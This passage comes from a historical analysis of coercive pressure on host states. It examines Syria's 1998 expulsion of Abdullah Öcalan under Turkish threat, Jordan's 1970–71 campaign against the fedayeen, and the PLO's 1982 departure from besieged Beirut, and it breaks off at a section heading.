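When they met at six that evening, Khaddam pressed Öcalan to leave without ordering him out. He said that Turkey, Israel and the United States were plotting against Syria with the PKK as a pretext, and asked how the two of them could remove it. Öcalan agreed about the plot but hesitated to leave. He suggested Cyprus, Greece or a camp in Iraq, and Khaddam suggested Armenia. Öcalan asked Syria to help through its diplomatic contacts, but Khaddam said it could not because it kept announcing that Öcalan was not in the country. When Öcalan said the arrangements might take a while, Khaddam and al-Hassan told him there was no time, because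 they did not know whether Turkey would strike that day or the next.

On 7 October, Prime Minister Mesut Yılmaz told the Turkish parliament that his government might ask it to authorise war. According to Roberts, Turkish aircraft flew into Syrian airspace during the crisis. Khaddam's papers date Öcalan's departure for Greece to 8 October. Most historians give 9 October, and Gökcan notes that a few put it as late as the 17th.

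Syria then told Turkey through Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, that it was ready to talk about security. Iran's foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, had also been travelling between the two capitals. A Turkish foreign ministry official, Korkmaz Haktanır, later said that Turkey would have gone to war without the Egyptian and Iranian mediation.

Turkey set the terms of the meeting. According to a later Al Majalla article based on more Syrian documents, Syria proposed Aleppo or Latakia as the venue, but the Turkish ambassador rejected both and refused to discuss anything except security. The delegations met on 19 October in the Turkish city of Adana, where most of the Turkish side stayed seated as the Syrians walked in. Al-Hassan signed for Syria the next day.

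### What Turkey asked for and what it got

The Adana agreement is titled "minutes". Syria Truth, a Syrian opposition website, published an English version, *The Adana Security Agreement signed by Syria and Turkey on 20/10/1998*, with an annex listing Turkey's demands. Neither government has officially published the annexes, so they are weaker evidence than the minutes. On most points Syria accepted the ban that Turkey wanted but avoided admitting anything or handing anyone over.

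| What Turkey asked for | What Syria conceded |
|---|---|
| Extradite Öcalan and his collaborators | Öcalan had left and would not be allowed back. Syria did not commit itself to extradite anyone. |
| Prosecute PKK members | Syria said that it had arrested many and gave Turkey their names, but did not undertake to arrest those who became active later. |
| Formally renounce its previous policy | Syria banned all PKK activity without admitting that it had ever supported any. |
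| End camps, weapons supplies, funding and propaganda | Syria agreed, and stated that the camps were already inactive. |
| Stop PKK members from passing through | Syria agreed to refuse them entry and transit. |
| Monitor whether the measures worked | The two sides agreed on a hotline and on two special representatives each at their diplomatic missions. Syria's delegates only referred a further monitoring system to Damascus. |
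| Stop inciting Arab League members against Turkey | The minutes contain nothing on this. |

Turkey had demanded extradition but settled for expulsion with some monitoring. The ambassador had already offered expulsion as an alternative during the crisis, which made compliance much easier for Assad because sending Öcalan to a Turkish court would have humiliated Syria and confirmed that he had been in Syria. On Lebanon, where the PKK had its main training facility, Turkey got only an agreement to discuss joint action if the Lebanese government consented.

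In 1987, Özal guaranteed Syria a flow of Euphrates water in return for its promise. Turkey made no concession on the river in 1998 and kept it off the agenda, so a new inducement cannot explain why Syria gave way.

The two sides' texts also differ. In the version on Syria Truth, Syria recognises the PKK as a terrorist organisation, while in Al Majalla's translation it agrees to designate the PKK an "outlawed organisation". When the Washington Institute assessed the agreement, Syria had not released the Arabic text, and the institute warned that it might contain ambiguities. The difference in wording is probably minor, since Al Majalla's version also refers to the "terrorist PKK leader".

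Two of the unofficial annexes would matter more if they are genuine. In one, both sides declare their border disputes over, which would mean Syria gave up its claim to Hatay. The other allows Turkey to take security measures up to five kilometres inside Syria if Syria fails to meet its obligations. Al Majalla's later article reports recent talks about extending this right to thirty kilometres, which suggests that the two governments treat it as real. Syria would then have accepted in advance a punishment for breaking the agreement, which the earlier deals seem to have lacked.

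### Which causes were new in 1998

Almost every commitment Syria made at Adana was already in the agreements of 1987, 1992 or 1993. Conditions that existed when Syria broke those agreements cannot by themselves explain why it expelled Öcalan in 1998.

Syria's exposed northern border is one such condition. Most of the Syrian army was in Lebanon or on the Golan front facing Israel, as it had been for years. Khaddam told Öcalan that Syria had no troops on the Turkish border. Gökcan, citing a Turkish account, describes a heavy Syrian deployment 30 to 40 kilometres from the border, with 36 Scud missiles, but the Washington Institute reports that Syria never reinforced the area. Khaddam's remark supports the Washington Institute's account, although he was trying to persuade Öcalan to leave and so had a motive to stress Syria's weakness.

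The loss of Soviet backing came too early to explain the timing of the expulsion. The Soviet Union, which had sold Syria advanced weapons on easy terms, collapsed in 1991, before Syria made its promises of 1992 and 1993. But the loss weakened Syria gradually, because it bought little new equipment in the 1990s while Turkey was rearming. Makovsky and Eisenstadt estimate that by October 1998 Turkey had about 175 F-16 fighters and Syria about 40 modern combat aircraft. Turkey's ground forces were twice the size of Syria's and had years of experience fighting the PKK. The gap had widened since 1993, and the Turks had grown more confident that they could punish Syria.

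Assad's government was also strong enough to act long before 1998. It had the united leadership and effective security services that Pearlman and Atzili think coercion requires, and Öcalan depended on it. In 1988 he told a Turkish journalist that Syria could definitely stop the PKK if it wanted to. Khaddam writes that he persuaded Öcalan to leave in July 1996 but that Öcalan did not go, and he admits that Syria did not follow through. Syria got Öcalan out in two or three days in 1998, so it could presumably have done so in 1996, but it lacked a strong enough reason then.

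But the PKK had become less valuable to Syria. In Fraiman's terms, Assad had little to lose at home by expelling a foreign group with no strong following in his own coalition, and he had less and less to lose abroad. The Brotherhood's revolt was long over. Turkey had gained the upper hand over the PKK in the second half of the 1990s, so Syria gained less by threatening to increase its support for the group. The PKK had also lost its protectors in Damascus. Harnisch and Kirchner trace how Assad's brothers Rifaat and Jamil and the intelligence chief Ali Duba lost power as Bashar al-Assad rose. Bashar took charge of Lebanese affairs in 1995 and reportedly made the PKK reduce its presence in Lebanon in 1997.

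These changes help to explain some smaller steps that Syria took before the crisis. In the summer of 1998, according to Harnisch and Kirchner, Syrian officials told Öcalan to close his camps and send his fighters away. On 6 October, al-Hassan reminded Öcalan that he had talked to him about leaving three months earlier. These steps may not mean that Syria was about to expel him anyway. Al-Hassan's earlier plan was for Öcalan to go to northern Iraq and hold a press conference to show that he was not in Syria, which resembles the trick of 1987, and Öcalan was still in Damascus when Turkey began to mobilise. It is also easier to argue in hindsight that he had lost his value to Syria. On 17 October, when reports of an expulsion were still unconfirmed, Makovsky and Eisenstadt judged the PKK so useful to Syria that Assad was unlikely to give it up for long.

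Turkey's military cooperation with Israel began in 1996, after Syria had made the promises it broke. Syrian leaders saw a danger of war on two fronts and could not safely move troops north. Israel tried to distance itself from the crisis and reduced its military activity near Syria, and Makovsky and Eisenstadt insist that Israel played no part in starting the crisis. But Syria acted on its belief that the danger was real, which appears both in Khaddam's notes of his private talk with Assad and in what he told Öcalan.

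That belief could have led Syria to refuse. If Turkey wanted to topple the government and the PKK was only a pretext, expelling Öcalan would not end the danger. Khaddam argued that without the pretext, Turkey would find it harder to justify an attack and Syria could more easily win Arab and international support. A host may therefore comply even when it doubts that the coercer will be satisfied, if complying would deprive the coercer of allies.

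American restraint on Turkey had also weakened. Gökcan argues that the American-backed peace talks between Israel and Syria in 1995 and 1996 had discouraged Turkey from considering war, but those talks had since failed. In August 1998 the United States bombed targets in Sudan and Afghanistan and declared that terrorists would have no safe havens, and Turkish commentators soon applied the same argument to Syria. In October, however, the American official Martin Indyk publicly told Turkey to "cool it" while also calling on Syria to end its support for the PKK.

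The newest factor was Turkey's threat. Turkey had warned Syria before, but according to the Washington Institute it had never done so as insistently, repeatedly and explicitly within a few weeks. The thesis *A turning point in turkish-syrian relations* analyses the crisis as coercive diplomacy, the political scientist Alexander George's term for roughly what Schelling called compellence. The dates support that reading. Syria had sheltered Öcalan for nineteen years, but after Demirel's threat on 1 October it arranged on the 5th to tell him to leave, and he was out of the country by about the 9th.

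Turkey may have been bluffing. Roberts calls the episode a "phoney crisis" in strictly military terms, because 10,000 troops were too few for a war. Haktanır later claimed that only mediation prevented one, though he was an official with an interest in making the threat look real. But Turkey's intentions matter less here than Syria's beliefs, and Khaddam and al-Hassan talked as if an attack might come at any moment. Khaddam feared strikes on the oil installations and wheat fields of the northeast, followed by an attempt to turn Syrians against a regime dominated by Assad's Alawite minority. Unless he invented the exchange, the threat was the immediate cause of the expulsion. The longer-term changes probably made it easier for Assad to give in, though we can't tell from one case whether he would have held out without them.

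Turkey and the mediators also left Assad a way to comply without admitting defeat. He could make his concessions to Egypt, a friendly Arab state, as much as to Turkey. Syria had always maintained that Öcalan was not in the country, so once he had left, its delegates could repeat this at Adana. The denials that had made cheating easy in earlier years now spared Syria a public surrender, and Sechser lists the need for such a surrender among the reasons compellent threats tend to fail. Demirel's message through Mubarak also gave Assad some assurance that one visible step would allow the Turkish army to stand down.

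Assad may not have meant the expulsion to be permanent. Khaddam advised Öcalan to hold a press conference abroad and then disappear, and spoke of a time when the situation would change. Al-Hassan said much the same, and Öcalan called the idea a useful manoeuvre. A month after Adana, Turkish officials were already complaining that Syria was slow to carry out the agreement, especially the monitoring. Turkish agents captured Öcalan in Kenya in February 1999, so we cannot know whether he would have returned to Damascus.

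## Did Israeli pressure get the PLO expelled from Jordan?

Expelling Öcalan carried little domestic risk for Syria's government. Expelling the PLO was riskier for King Hussein of Jordan, who had thousands of armed Palestinians in his capital and many Palestinians among his subjects and soldiers. Israel repeatedly struck Jordan in response to raids that these fighters, the fedayeen, launched from Jordanian territory. Between September 1970 and July 1971, Hussein's army drove them out. The expulsion lasted and went further than Israel's demand for a quiet border, but Israeli strikes were not its main cause.

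### What Hussein risked

Jordan took in about 500,000 Palestinian refugees after the 1948 war, and in 1950 it annexed the West Bank and gave its people citizenship. Israel captured the West Bank in June 1967, and more refugees crossed the Jordan River. By 1970 refugees made up nearly 700,000 of Jordan's 2.2 million people, according to the CIA's May 1970 intelligence memorandum *King Husayn's Dilemma Growing Sharper*.

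Before 1967 the fedayeen were a minor force. *The Palestinian Resistance Before Black September* (Abalos 2013), a history thesis, traces Fatah, later the largest group, to a few dozen men in 1958. The Arab armies' defeat in 1967 persuaded many Palestinians that they would have to fight for themselves, and the groups built up bases in Jordan to raid Israel and the land it had occupied. By May 1970 the CIA counted about 30 groups there. Around half of the fighters belonged to Fatah, two or three thousand to Saiqa, which Syria ran, and about a thousand to the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), which wanted to overthrow Jordan's monarchy.

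If Hussein attacked the fedayeen, his army might split, because many soldiers sympathised with the Palestinian cause. Iraq had kept troops in Jordan since 1967 and supplied the fedayeen, so it might join their side. But if Hussein left them alone, Israel would go on striking his country and his police would lose control of the towns. The CIA also thought his commanders, impatient to fight, might take over the government.

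### From Samu to the East Ghor canal

In reprisal for Palestinian attacks, Israel raided the West Bank villages of Qibya in October 1953, Qalqilya in October 1956 and Samu on 13 November 1966. Ashton (2006) argues in *Pulling the Strings*, a study of Hussein's part in the 1970 crisis, that these raids angered the king's Palestinian subjects by showing that he could not protect them. The Samu raid came five months after Hussein had publicly given up hope of cooperating with the PLO. Israel was punishing a government that had already turned against the organisation, and the raid made that position harder to defend at home. In May 1967 Hussein joined Egypt's alliance against Israel and, at Nasser's request, flew back to Jordan with the PLO's leader.

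On 21 March 1968 Israeli troops attacked Karameh, a village and refugee camp in the Jordan Valley where Yasser Arafat, the leader of Fatah, had his headquarters. The attack was a reprisal for Fatah's bombing of a bus carrying schoolchildren in the Negev desert. Hussein had tried to prevent it by sending a secret message through the American State Department, in which he expressed regret for the bombing and asked for information that would help him find the culprits. Jordanian artillery wrecked several Israeli tanks, the fedayeen stood their ground, and after the Israelis withdrew the Jordanians paraded the abandoned tanks through Amman.

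The army believed it had won the battle, but Fatah got the credit, and Arafat became chairman of the PLO in February 1969. Britain's ambassador in Tel Aviv judged at the time that the raid had backfired. Gideon Rafael, a senior Israeli diplomat, later admitted that it had given Fatah "an enormous uplift". By November 1968, according to the CIA, uniformed fedayeen were setting up roadblocks in central Amman, detaining civilians and collecting taxes. Hussein had also learned that an apology and an offer to hunt down the bombers would not spare him a reprisal, so he had little reason to expect that doing more would protect him.

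Morris Draper, then a diplomat at the American embassy, recalled in an oral history interview published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that Israeli aircraft continued to bomb the outskirts of Amman often, and that he once saw a raid himself. The Jordan Valley, the country's richest farmland, lay almost empty because Israeli forces fired on anything that moved there, killing some landowners who had only come to see their farms. Under these attacks the fedayeen left their forward bases in the valley during 1969 and moved into the towns, above all Amman, which put them further from Israel but much closer to the king.

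In the summer of 1969 Israel breached the East Ghor canal, which irrigated Jordan's side of the valley, and refused to let Jordan repair it until Hussein imposed quiet along the ceasefire line. The CIA thought he did his best to comply, and described the result as his first tentative effort to place meaningful restraints on the fedayeen. In early May 1970 Fatah tried to shell Israeli units near a stretch of the canal under repair. The Jordanian army responded by clearing three fedayeen camps and destroying their weapons and supplies.

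The canal is the best evidence that Israeli pressure could change what Jordan did. Israel's demand was limited, and Hussein could see what he would get in return, whereas air strikes came whether or not he had tried to prevent a raid. But he complied only along the border. In August 1969 fedayeen police controlled the crowds at demonstrations in Amman while the Jordanian police stood by. Bombing also did not reliably turn his army against the fighters. On 3 June 1970, after Palestinians fired rockets at the Israeli town of Beit Shean and Israel bombed Irbid in northern Jordan, the Jordanian army shelled the Israeli city of Tiberias.

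### Agreements without enforcement

Hussein first tried to control the fedayeen by negotiation. Country Studies' *The Guerrilla Crisis* describes a confrontation in November 1968, when the government tried to disarm the refugee camps and then accepted a compromise that favoured the Palestinians. After another crisis in April 1969, emergency meetings produced a similar truce.

On 10 February 1970 the government issued twelve decrees requiring the fedayeen to obey the law. It had not warned them or the army. Clashes with the police left 60 people dead, and within two days Hussein suspended the decrees. The fedayeen then published similar rules that they would enforce themselves. The settlement of 22 February left enforcement unresolved, and the fedayeen went on ignoring the police.

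Around this time, according to Yigal Allon, Israel's deputy prime minister, Israel let Hussein know that it would not take advantage if he moved troops into Amman. Hussein had lacked such an assurance at Karameh. He did not act on it for seven months, so fear of an Israeli attack from behind was probably not his main reason for waiting.

In May the king reportedly agreed with Arafat to rein in the more radical groups together, but Arafat could not make them obey. Abalos argues that competition for recruits and money pushed the groups to take greater risks. On 9 June gunmen attacked the king's motorcade. The PFLP then seized 68 foreigners in two Amman hotels and demanded that the king dismiss two hardline commanders, his uncle and his cousin. He gave in, which angered the army. L. Dean Brown, who arrived as American ambassador in September, told ADST that shortly before Brown's arrival the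 king had reviewed an armoured unit and found a brassiere flying from the commander's tank. According to Brown, the commander said that his men might as well dress like women if they had to behave like them.

Hussein and the PLO reached another agreement in July. Later that month he accepted an American ceasefire plan that the PLO rejected, and at the end of August radical delegates at a Palestinian congress in Amman called for his overthrow. Fatah did not endorse the call.

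### September 1970

On 1 September the PFLP tried again to kill the king. On the 6th it hijacked three airliners and flew two of them to Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan, where a fourth joined them on the 9th. The PFLP blew up the aircraft and kept 54 hostages. The PLO's leadership suspended the PFLP, but Hussein's government had lost control of part of its territory with the international press watching.

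According to *September Campaign* (al-Hindi, Boarshi and Mousa, 1971), a chronology from the Palestinian Research Centre in Beirut, government and PLO negotiators agreed on 15 September to pull their forces out of the streets, and Amman's radio broadcast the terms that evening. Hussein had already scheduled his offensive for the next day and had told selected British and American officials. He postponed it to the 17th because a fortune-teller in London, consulted by his sister-in-law, thought the 16th was unlucky.

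Palestinian writers therefore have good grounds for regarding the last agreement as a cover for the attack. It is less clear whether the fedayeen were planning their own attack. Mudar Badran, who had headed Jordan's intelligence service until August, says a PLO official told him in 1973 that Fatah had planned to act on 19 September. Arafat's deputy denied that Fatah wanted power in Amman, and according to al-Hindi and colleagues, the PLO command refused to let its fighters in Zarqa strike first on the night of the 16th.

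The army attacked at dawn with tanks and heavy fire, but by the end of the first day it was far from controlling Amman. In the north, the fedayeen declared a "liberated area" around Irbid. Shortly after midnight on the 19th, units of a Syrian-backed Palestinian force crossed the border to help them, and on the 20th a Syrian armoured brigade followed, its tanks hastily repainted with Palestinian markings. The Jordanians fell back at first, but on the 22nd and 23rd their aircraft and ground forces drove the Syrians out.

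Syria's defence minister, Hafez al-Assad, had kept his air force on the ground. Assad said he was trying to prevent escalation. Riedel, a former CIA officer who wrote about the crisis in 2020, thinks Assad wanted to humiliate Salah Jadid, the rival who had sent in the tanks and whom Assad overthrew two months later.

Iraq's troops also stayed out. Riedel, relying on the memoir of the CIA officer Jack O'Connell, credits a Jordanian deception in which agents sold Iraq a forged American plan for air attacks on its forces, and a Jordanian commander then told the Iraqi attaché that the Americans were ready to strike. Hussein guessed that Baghdad did not trust its soldiers, and Ashton points to a power struggle in the Iraqi leadership. Even if the deception happened as O'Connell described, it may not be the reason Iraq held back.

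The army did not split, so Hussein had the cohesion that Pearlman and Atzili say a host needs. Counts of the soldiers who left differ because Sorby's *Jordan in the Struggle for Its Own Survival, 1967* (2022) includes Palestinians who took off their uniforms and went home, while Riedel counts only those who went over to the fedayeen.

| | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jordanian army | 50,000, CIA | 65,000, Riedel |
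| Fedayeen in Jordan | 8,000 to 10,000 in May 1970, CIA | 15,000 to 20,000 in September, Riedel |
| Soldiers who left the army | about 300 defectors, Riedel | about 5,000 who defected or stayed at home, Sorby |
| Palestinians killed | about 3,000 fighters and civilians in September, Sorby | 3,000 to 4,000 fighters alone by July 1971, Riedel |

Riedel also reports that 537 Jordanian soldiers were killed and 600 Syrians were killed or wounded, and he puts the Iraqi force in Jordan at 20,000 or more, with 200 tanks. Nobody has a reliable count of civilian deaths. If both the CIA's number of fedayeen and Riedel's death toll were right, 30 to 50 per cent of the fighters would have died, so the CIA's figure is probably too low for September.

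### From Cairo to Ajlun

On 27 September Hussein and Arafat signed a ceasefire in Cairo under pressure from other Arab governments. It let the fedayeen stay in Jordan and move freely, and required both sides to withdraw from the cities. Israeli and Western observers thought Arafat had got the better terms. Nasser, who had brokered the ceasefire and was Fatah's most important backer, died the next day.

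A month later Hussein appointed Wasfi al-Tall, a firm opponent of the fedayeen, as prime minister. Tall said he wanted a partnership with Fatah while his army took one place after another, in fights too small to provoke the united Arab opposition Hussein had met in Cairo. In January 1971 the PLO agreed to put its militias' weapons into guarded stores. In March the army attacked the fedayeen in Irbid, and in April they withdrew from Amman. Al-Hindi and colleagues write that the leadership was divided between those who wanted to resist this gradual encroachment and those who hoped that leaving the capital would end it.

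By May the army had pushed the remaining fighters into the wooded hills around Ajlun and Jerash in the north-west. It began its final assault on 13 July and took the main positions in four days. It killed or captured most of the fighters. Others escaped to Syria, and more than fifty crossed the Jordan River and surrendered to Israel. On 19 July Tall announced that no fedayeen bases remained in Jordan. Saudi and Egyptian mediators arranged talks in Jeddah that autumn, which failed because Jordan treated the earlier agreements as no longer in force. In November gunmen from the Black September Organization murdered Tall in Cairo. By then the PLO was re-establishing itself in Lebanon.

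### Help is not coercion

President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later claimed much of the credit for saving Hussein. On 20 September Hussein asked Britain for "Israeli or other air intervention" against the Syrians, or at least the threat of it. Britain passed the request to Washington, and Kissinger passed it to Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, who complained that the United States was acting like a mailman. Later that evening Kissinger told Rabin that Washington would look favourably on an Israeli attack if reconnaissance confirmed a major invasion.

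Israel answered with seven questions, the most important of which was whether Hussein would request its help himself and coordinate with it. He would accept air strikes but wanted no Israeli ground troops in Jordan. While the governments were still discussing this, his own forces pushed the Syrians back.

King Hussein received some outside help. Israel strengthened its forces near Syria and passed on intelligence about the Syrian retreat, and the United States moved a second aircraft carrier towards the eastern Mediterranean. During the fighting, Nixon promised to replace all the equipment that Jordan lost. American and British arms had already helped to rebuild Jordan's army after 1967, and Pakistani advisers had trained it.

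Ashton and Riedel both think the American and Israeli part was small. Assad's remark about escalation leaves some doubt, because he may have had Israel's air force in mind. But even if outside support had decided the battle, the expulsion would not be a success for coercion. Coercion raises what a host loses by refusing, whereas arms and intelligence lower what it loses by acting. Nixon did not threaten to harm Jordan if it stopped fighting, and he made his promise after Hussein had attacked. When Hussein asked before the offensive what Washington would do if Syria invaded, Ambassador Brown reported that the king only wanted "his hand held". A list of cases that recorded only Israel's pressure and Jordan's expulsion of the PLO would credit the earlier reprisals with whatever this help achieved.

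Hussein also feared his Israeli helpers. On 15 September his court complained to Brown that Israeli scouts in the Jordan Valley seemed to be preparing an invasion. The fear was reasonable. Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, thought that if Israel entered Irbid it would be hard to give the town back, and on 23 September he said on television that Israel would not mourn Hussein if his successor was willing to make peace. The danger that Israel might seize territory if the monarchy collapsed gave Hussein another reason to win quickly. But Israel had not promised to stay out if he expelled the PLO.

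### Why Hussein acted

The simplest argument that Israeli pressure got the PLO expelled is that it worked with a delay. Country Studies and Abalos both list the reprisals among the king's concerns, and in January 1971 Tall declared that he would not let the fedayeen attack Israel from Jordanian soil, which is what Israel had been demanding. The canal episode shows that Hussein could respond to Israeli threats. Yet for more than two years after Karameh he answered them with truces and border patrols, and Ashton and Riedel report no new Israeli demand in the weeks before he attacked the fedayeen.

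Dayan wrote in his memoirs that without Israel's sharp reprisals, the Jordanian government would have reached a modus vivendi with the fedayeen. But Hussein did reach one in November 1968, April 1969, February 1970 and July 1970, while the reprisals continued. These truces failed mainly because the government and the fedayeen could not agree on who would police Jordan's towns.

There is more evidence that the reprisals strengthened the fedayeen and weakened the king. Karameh made Fatah popular, the bombing drove fighters into Amman, and each strike showed that the army could not defend the country. But this explains how the crisis grew, not why Hussein ended it. If he had only been losing ground, he might have kept making concessions, as the CIA thought he could for some time.

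The threat to the throne explains the timing best. Between June and September 1970 the PFLP twice tried to kill Hussein, made him dismiss his own commanders and took over an airfield, while his officers grew openly contemptuous. His demands also fit this explanation. The February decrees concerned obedience to Jordanian law, and after September he continued until no independent force was left, although a quiet border would have satisfied Israel. During the fighting he called it "a cancer operation" to save Jordan's life. That remark reached British officials who were already sympathetic, but it is consistent with his actions. In Fraiman's terms, the domestic cost of acting against the fedayeen was very high in February, but by September leaving them alone looked more dangerous.

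Israeli pressure contributed to the PLO's expulsion from Jordan, though not in the way a coercer intends. By driving the fedayeen out of the Jordan Valley, Israel pushed them into a contest with the government for control of Amman. Nobody seems to have planned this, and it could easily have ended the other way. In May 1970 the CIA could not say whether the Jordanian army would fire on the Palestinians. If it had refused, or if Iraqi troops had joined the Palestinian side, Israel's reprisals would have helped the PLO take over Jordan.

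## How was the PLO made to leave Lebanon?

Hussein's army obeyed his order to attack the fedayeen, but Lebanon's government could not count on its army to do the same. After 1971, it also had to deal with many of the fighters Jordan had driven out. Israel struck Lebanon for more than thirteen years without getting the PLO expelled. The PLO's leaders and fighters left Beirut only in August 1982, after the Israeli army had surrounded them there, and the Lebanese government's role was mostly to carry messages.

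### The Cairo Agreement

Under an unwritten pact of 1943, Lebanon's president is a Maronite Christian, its prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of its parliament a Shi'ite Muslim. Until the civil war, Christians also held six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. Most Palestinian refugees were Sunni. Many Sunni and left-wing politicians saw the fedayeen as allies in their campaign for a larger share of power, while most Maronite leaders saw them as a danger to the state. Ordering an attack on the fedayeen therefore meant taking sides in a Lebanese dispute, and the army, which had many Christian officers and many Muslim soldiers, might break up over it.

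On 26 December 1968, PFLP gunmen who had come from Beirut attacked an Israeli airliner in Athens and killed a passenger. Two days later, to punish Lebanon for letting such groups use its territory, Israeli commandos landed at Beirut airport and blew up 13 airliners belonging to Arab companies, killing nobody. The Lebanese government fell within two weeks, amid protests that it had failed to defend the country. The next prime minister, Rashid Karami, resigned after the army clashed with the fedayeen and their supporters in April 1969, and Lebanon had no working cabinet for about seven months.

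On 3 November 1969 the Lebanese army's commander, Emile Bustani, signed an agreement with Arafat in Cairo, with Nasser mediating. The Cairo Agreement allowed Palestinians to run the refugee camps through their own committees, to keep armed posts there, and to cross southern Lebanon to the Israeli border with the army's help. It formally preserved Lebanon's full authority. Less than a year after the airport raid, Lebanon had formally accepted the activity that Israel wanted it to stop. Egypt and Syria had pressed Lebanon hard to compromise, so the raid was probably not the main reason, but it did not help the ministers who wanted to restrain the fedayeen. Parliament did not annul the agreement until 1987.

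The Lebanese army once tried to do what Jordan's army had done. In April 1973 Israeli commandos killed three PLO leaders in their Beirut apartments, and the Sunni prime minister resigned when the president refused to dismiss the army's commander. In May the army fought the fedayeen, and Lebanese aircraft bombed a refugee camp. Syria closed its border with Lebanon in protest, Muslim politicians objected, and the fighting ended with a protocol that reaffirmed the Cairo Agreement. Hussein had also faced Arab anger in 1970, but he didn't need a Sunni prime minister's consent to continue.

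Lebanon's civil war began in April 1975, and the army split early in 1976, partly along religious lines. After that, no Lebanese institution could have expelled the PLO, whatever Israel did to the country. In March 1978, after a Palestinian attack on a bus killed more than 30 Israelis, Israel invaded the south as far as the Litani river, which reaches the sea about 30 kilometres north of the border. The United Nations sent a peacekeeping force, UNIFIL, and Israel handed a strip along the border to an allied Lebanese militia.

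Israel got a quieter border by dealing with the PLO itself. In July 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed PLO offices in a crowded part of Beirut, and the PLO shelled northern Israel for days. President Ronald Reagan's envoy, Philip Habib, then arranged an indirect ceasefire between the two that largely held along the border for almost a year. This suggests that the PLO could restrain its fighters when it had a reason to, which the Lebanese government could not do.

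### The siege

Israel's defence minister, Ariel Sharon, wanted more than quiet on the border. Haaretz's *What Historical Mossad Files Reveal About ‘Israel’s Most Planned War’* quotes official passages on the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that date the preparations for an invasion to mid-1981. In January 1982 Sharon told the Maronite leader Pierre Gemayel that Israel was embarking on a full-scale war which ought to change relations between the two countries. According to Gordon's *Israeli Invasion Sequels*, Washington tried to preserve the ceasefire and sent Habib back in February. On 3 June gunmen from a Palestinian faction hostile to Arafat shot Israel's ambassador in London, and Israel invaded three days later. By mid-June its army and its Maronite allies had encircled West Beirut.

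Israel now besieged the PLO directly instead of trying to make Beirut act against it, and the Lebanese government became a go-between. American telegrams published in the State Department's *Lebanese Crisis* (1982) show how this worked. On 29 June Habib warned Prime Minister Shafik Wazzan that the Israeli army was "poised around Beirut in great strength" and that he would not let the PLO string him along. Wazzan had passed on proposals directly from the PLO, including one for a symbolic military presence in Lebanon. That evening Habib told him that his instructions ruled out any PLO military presence, even a symbolic one. Wazzan wondered ironically how this differed from Israel's position, and said that Habib had taken his ideas and buried them.

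The PLO had been trying to stay in some form for at least a week. *Khaddam's memoirs* describe Arafat's offer to make the Palestinian presence political, as in other Arab countries, if certain conditions were met. On 23 June, Washington rejected any continued military presence, and Arafat was furious.

Even when the PLO was ready to leave, its fighters needed a country that would take them. Secretary of State George Shultz described how hard it was to find one in a July memo to Reagan, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Habib Meetings Regarding Lebanon War Ceasefire*. In 1998 Syria had to expel only one man, Abdullah Öcalan, who arranged his own flight. In Lebanon, Israel's ally, the United States, had to find new hosts for thousands of armed men before they could leave, and the siege continued during the search. By 20 July American officials feared that Israel would storm Beirut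 and that the world would blame the United States for the bloodshed, according to a Jewish Virtual Library summary of their discussions.

The daily chronology of the Institute for Palestine Studies, a Palestinian research organisation, helps to date the PLO's decision. According to its entry *Monday, August 2, 1982*, Israeli officials insisted that the PLO would leave only under military pressure and said it had still made no firm commitment. On 10 August, the chronology records, Israel accepted Habib's plan "in principle" and bombed West Beirut. The heaviest bombardment came on 12 August. Police counted 156 dead civilians, and the PLO claimed 500 killed and injured. By the next day, according to the chronology, Israel's cabinet had limited Sharon's power to order such attacks, and the PLO had told Habib how many fighters would leave and where they would go.

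The last bombardment probably did little to make the PLO leave. The PLO's list followed within a day of Sharon defending the bombardment, but the PLO was already bargaining over the terms of its departure in the first week of August, when Habib gave it written assurances about the safety of the refugee camps. The siege as a whole explains why the PLO gave up its demand to stay, since nothing else had changed so much since June. The PLO's Lebanese allies also had growing reason to want it gone, because Israel was destroying their city. The harm to the host did matter, but through the PLO's dependence on these allies, without any order from the government.

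Israel did not storm West Beirut during the siege, so the PLO's departure was not fully forced. MERIP's *The Kahan Report, Mossad and the Massacres* (1983) attributes the lack of an assault first to the PLO's resistance and then to the negotiated withdrawal. In early September 1982, the Beirut newspaper An-Nahar estimated that the invasion had killed nearly 18,000 people in Lebanon, more than 5,000 of them in and around Beirut. Israel disputed such figures.

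### The terms of departure

The plan of 20 August, reproduced in Palquest's *Departure Plan* (1982), covered the departure of "all the PLO leadership, offices, and combatants in Beirut". A multinational force of French, Italian and American troops was to help the Lebanese army supervise the departure, which had to finish within two weeks. The Americans sent about 800 men, who would not engage in combat. If the PLO fell behind the agreed schedule, the force would leave at once and the PLO would lose its protection.

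Several terms let the PLO leave without surrendering. Each fighter could take one personal weapon and ammunition. The PLO handed its heavy weapons to the Lebanese army "as gifts", and its own leaders organised the departure. A proportionate share of the leadership had to travel with the fighters at every stage, which made it harder for commanders to escape first or stay behind. The PLO also had to return its Israeli prisoners through the Red Cross.

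Ships and road convoys were to take the fighters to Jordan, Iraq, Tunisia, North and South Yemen, Syria, Sudan and Algeria. Arafat left on 30 August and set up his headquarters in Tunis. When the last group sailed for Syria on 1 September, the State Department counted approximately 8,300 PLO members who had left in 12 days, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Habib to Return to Washington Next Week to Receive Medal of Honor*. Many histories give totals of around 14,000, which also include Syrian soldiers and Palestinian units under Syrian command.

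The PLO had left Beirut but not Lebanon. On 29 August Habib cabled Washington that another 10,000 to 12,000 PLO fighters were probably still in the north and east, and that moving them abroad would make the Beirut withdrawal "look simple" (Reagan Library, *Israel/Lebanon (Phase II) 1982 (1)*). He added that the Lebanese would have to work hard to stop those who had left from coming back. Arafat came back in 1983, to the northern city of Tripoli. Syrian-backed Palestinian rebels besieged him there, and he left by sea that December.

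### Sabra and Shatila

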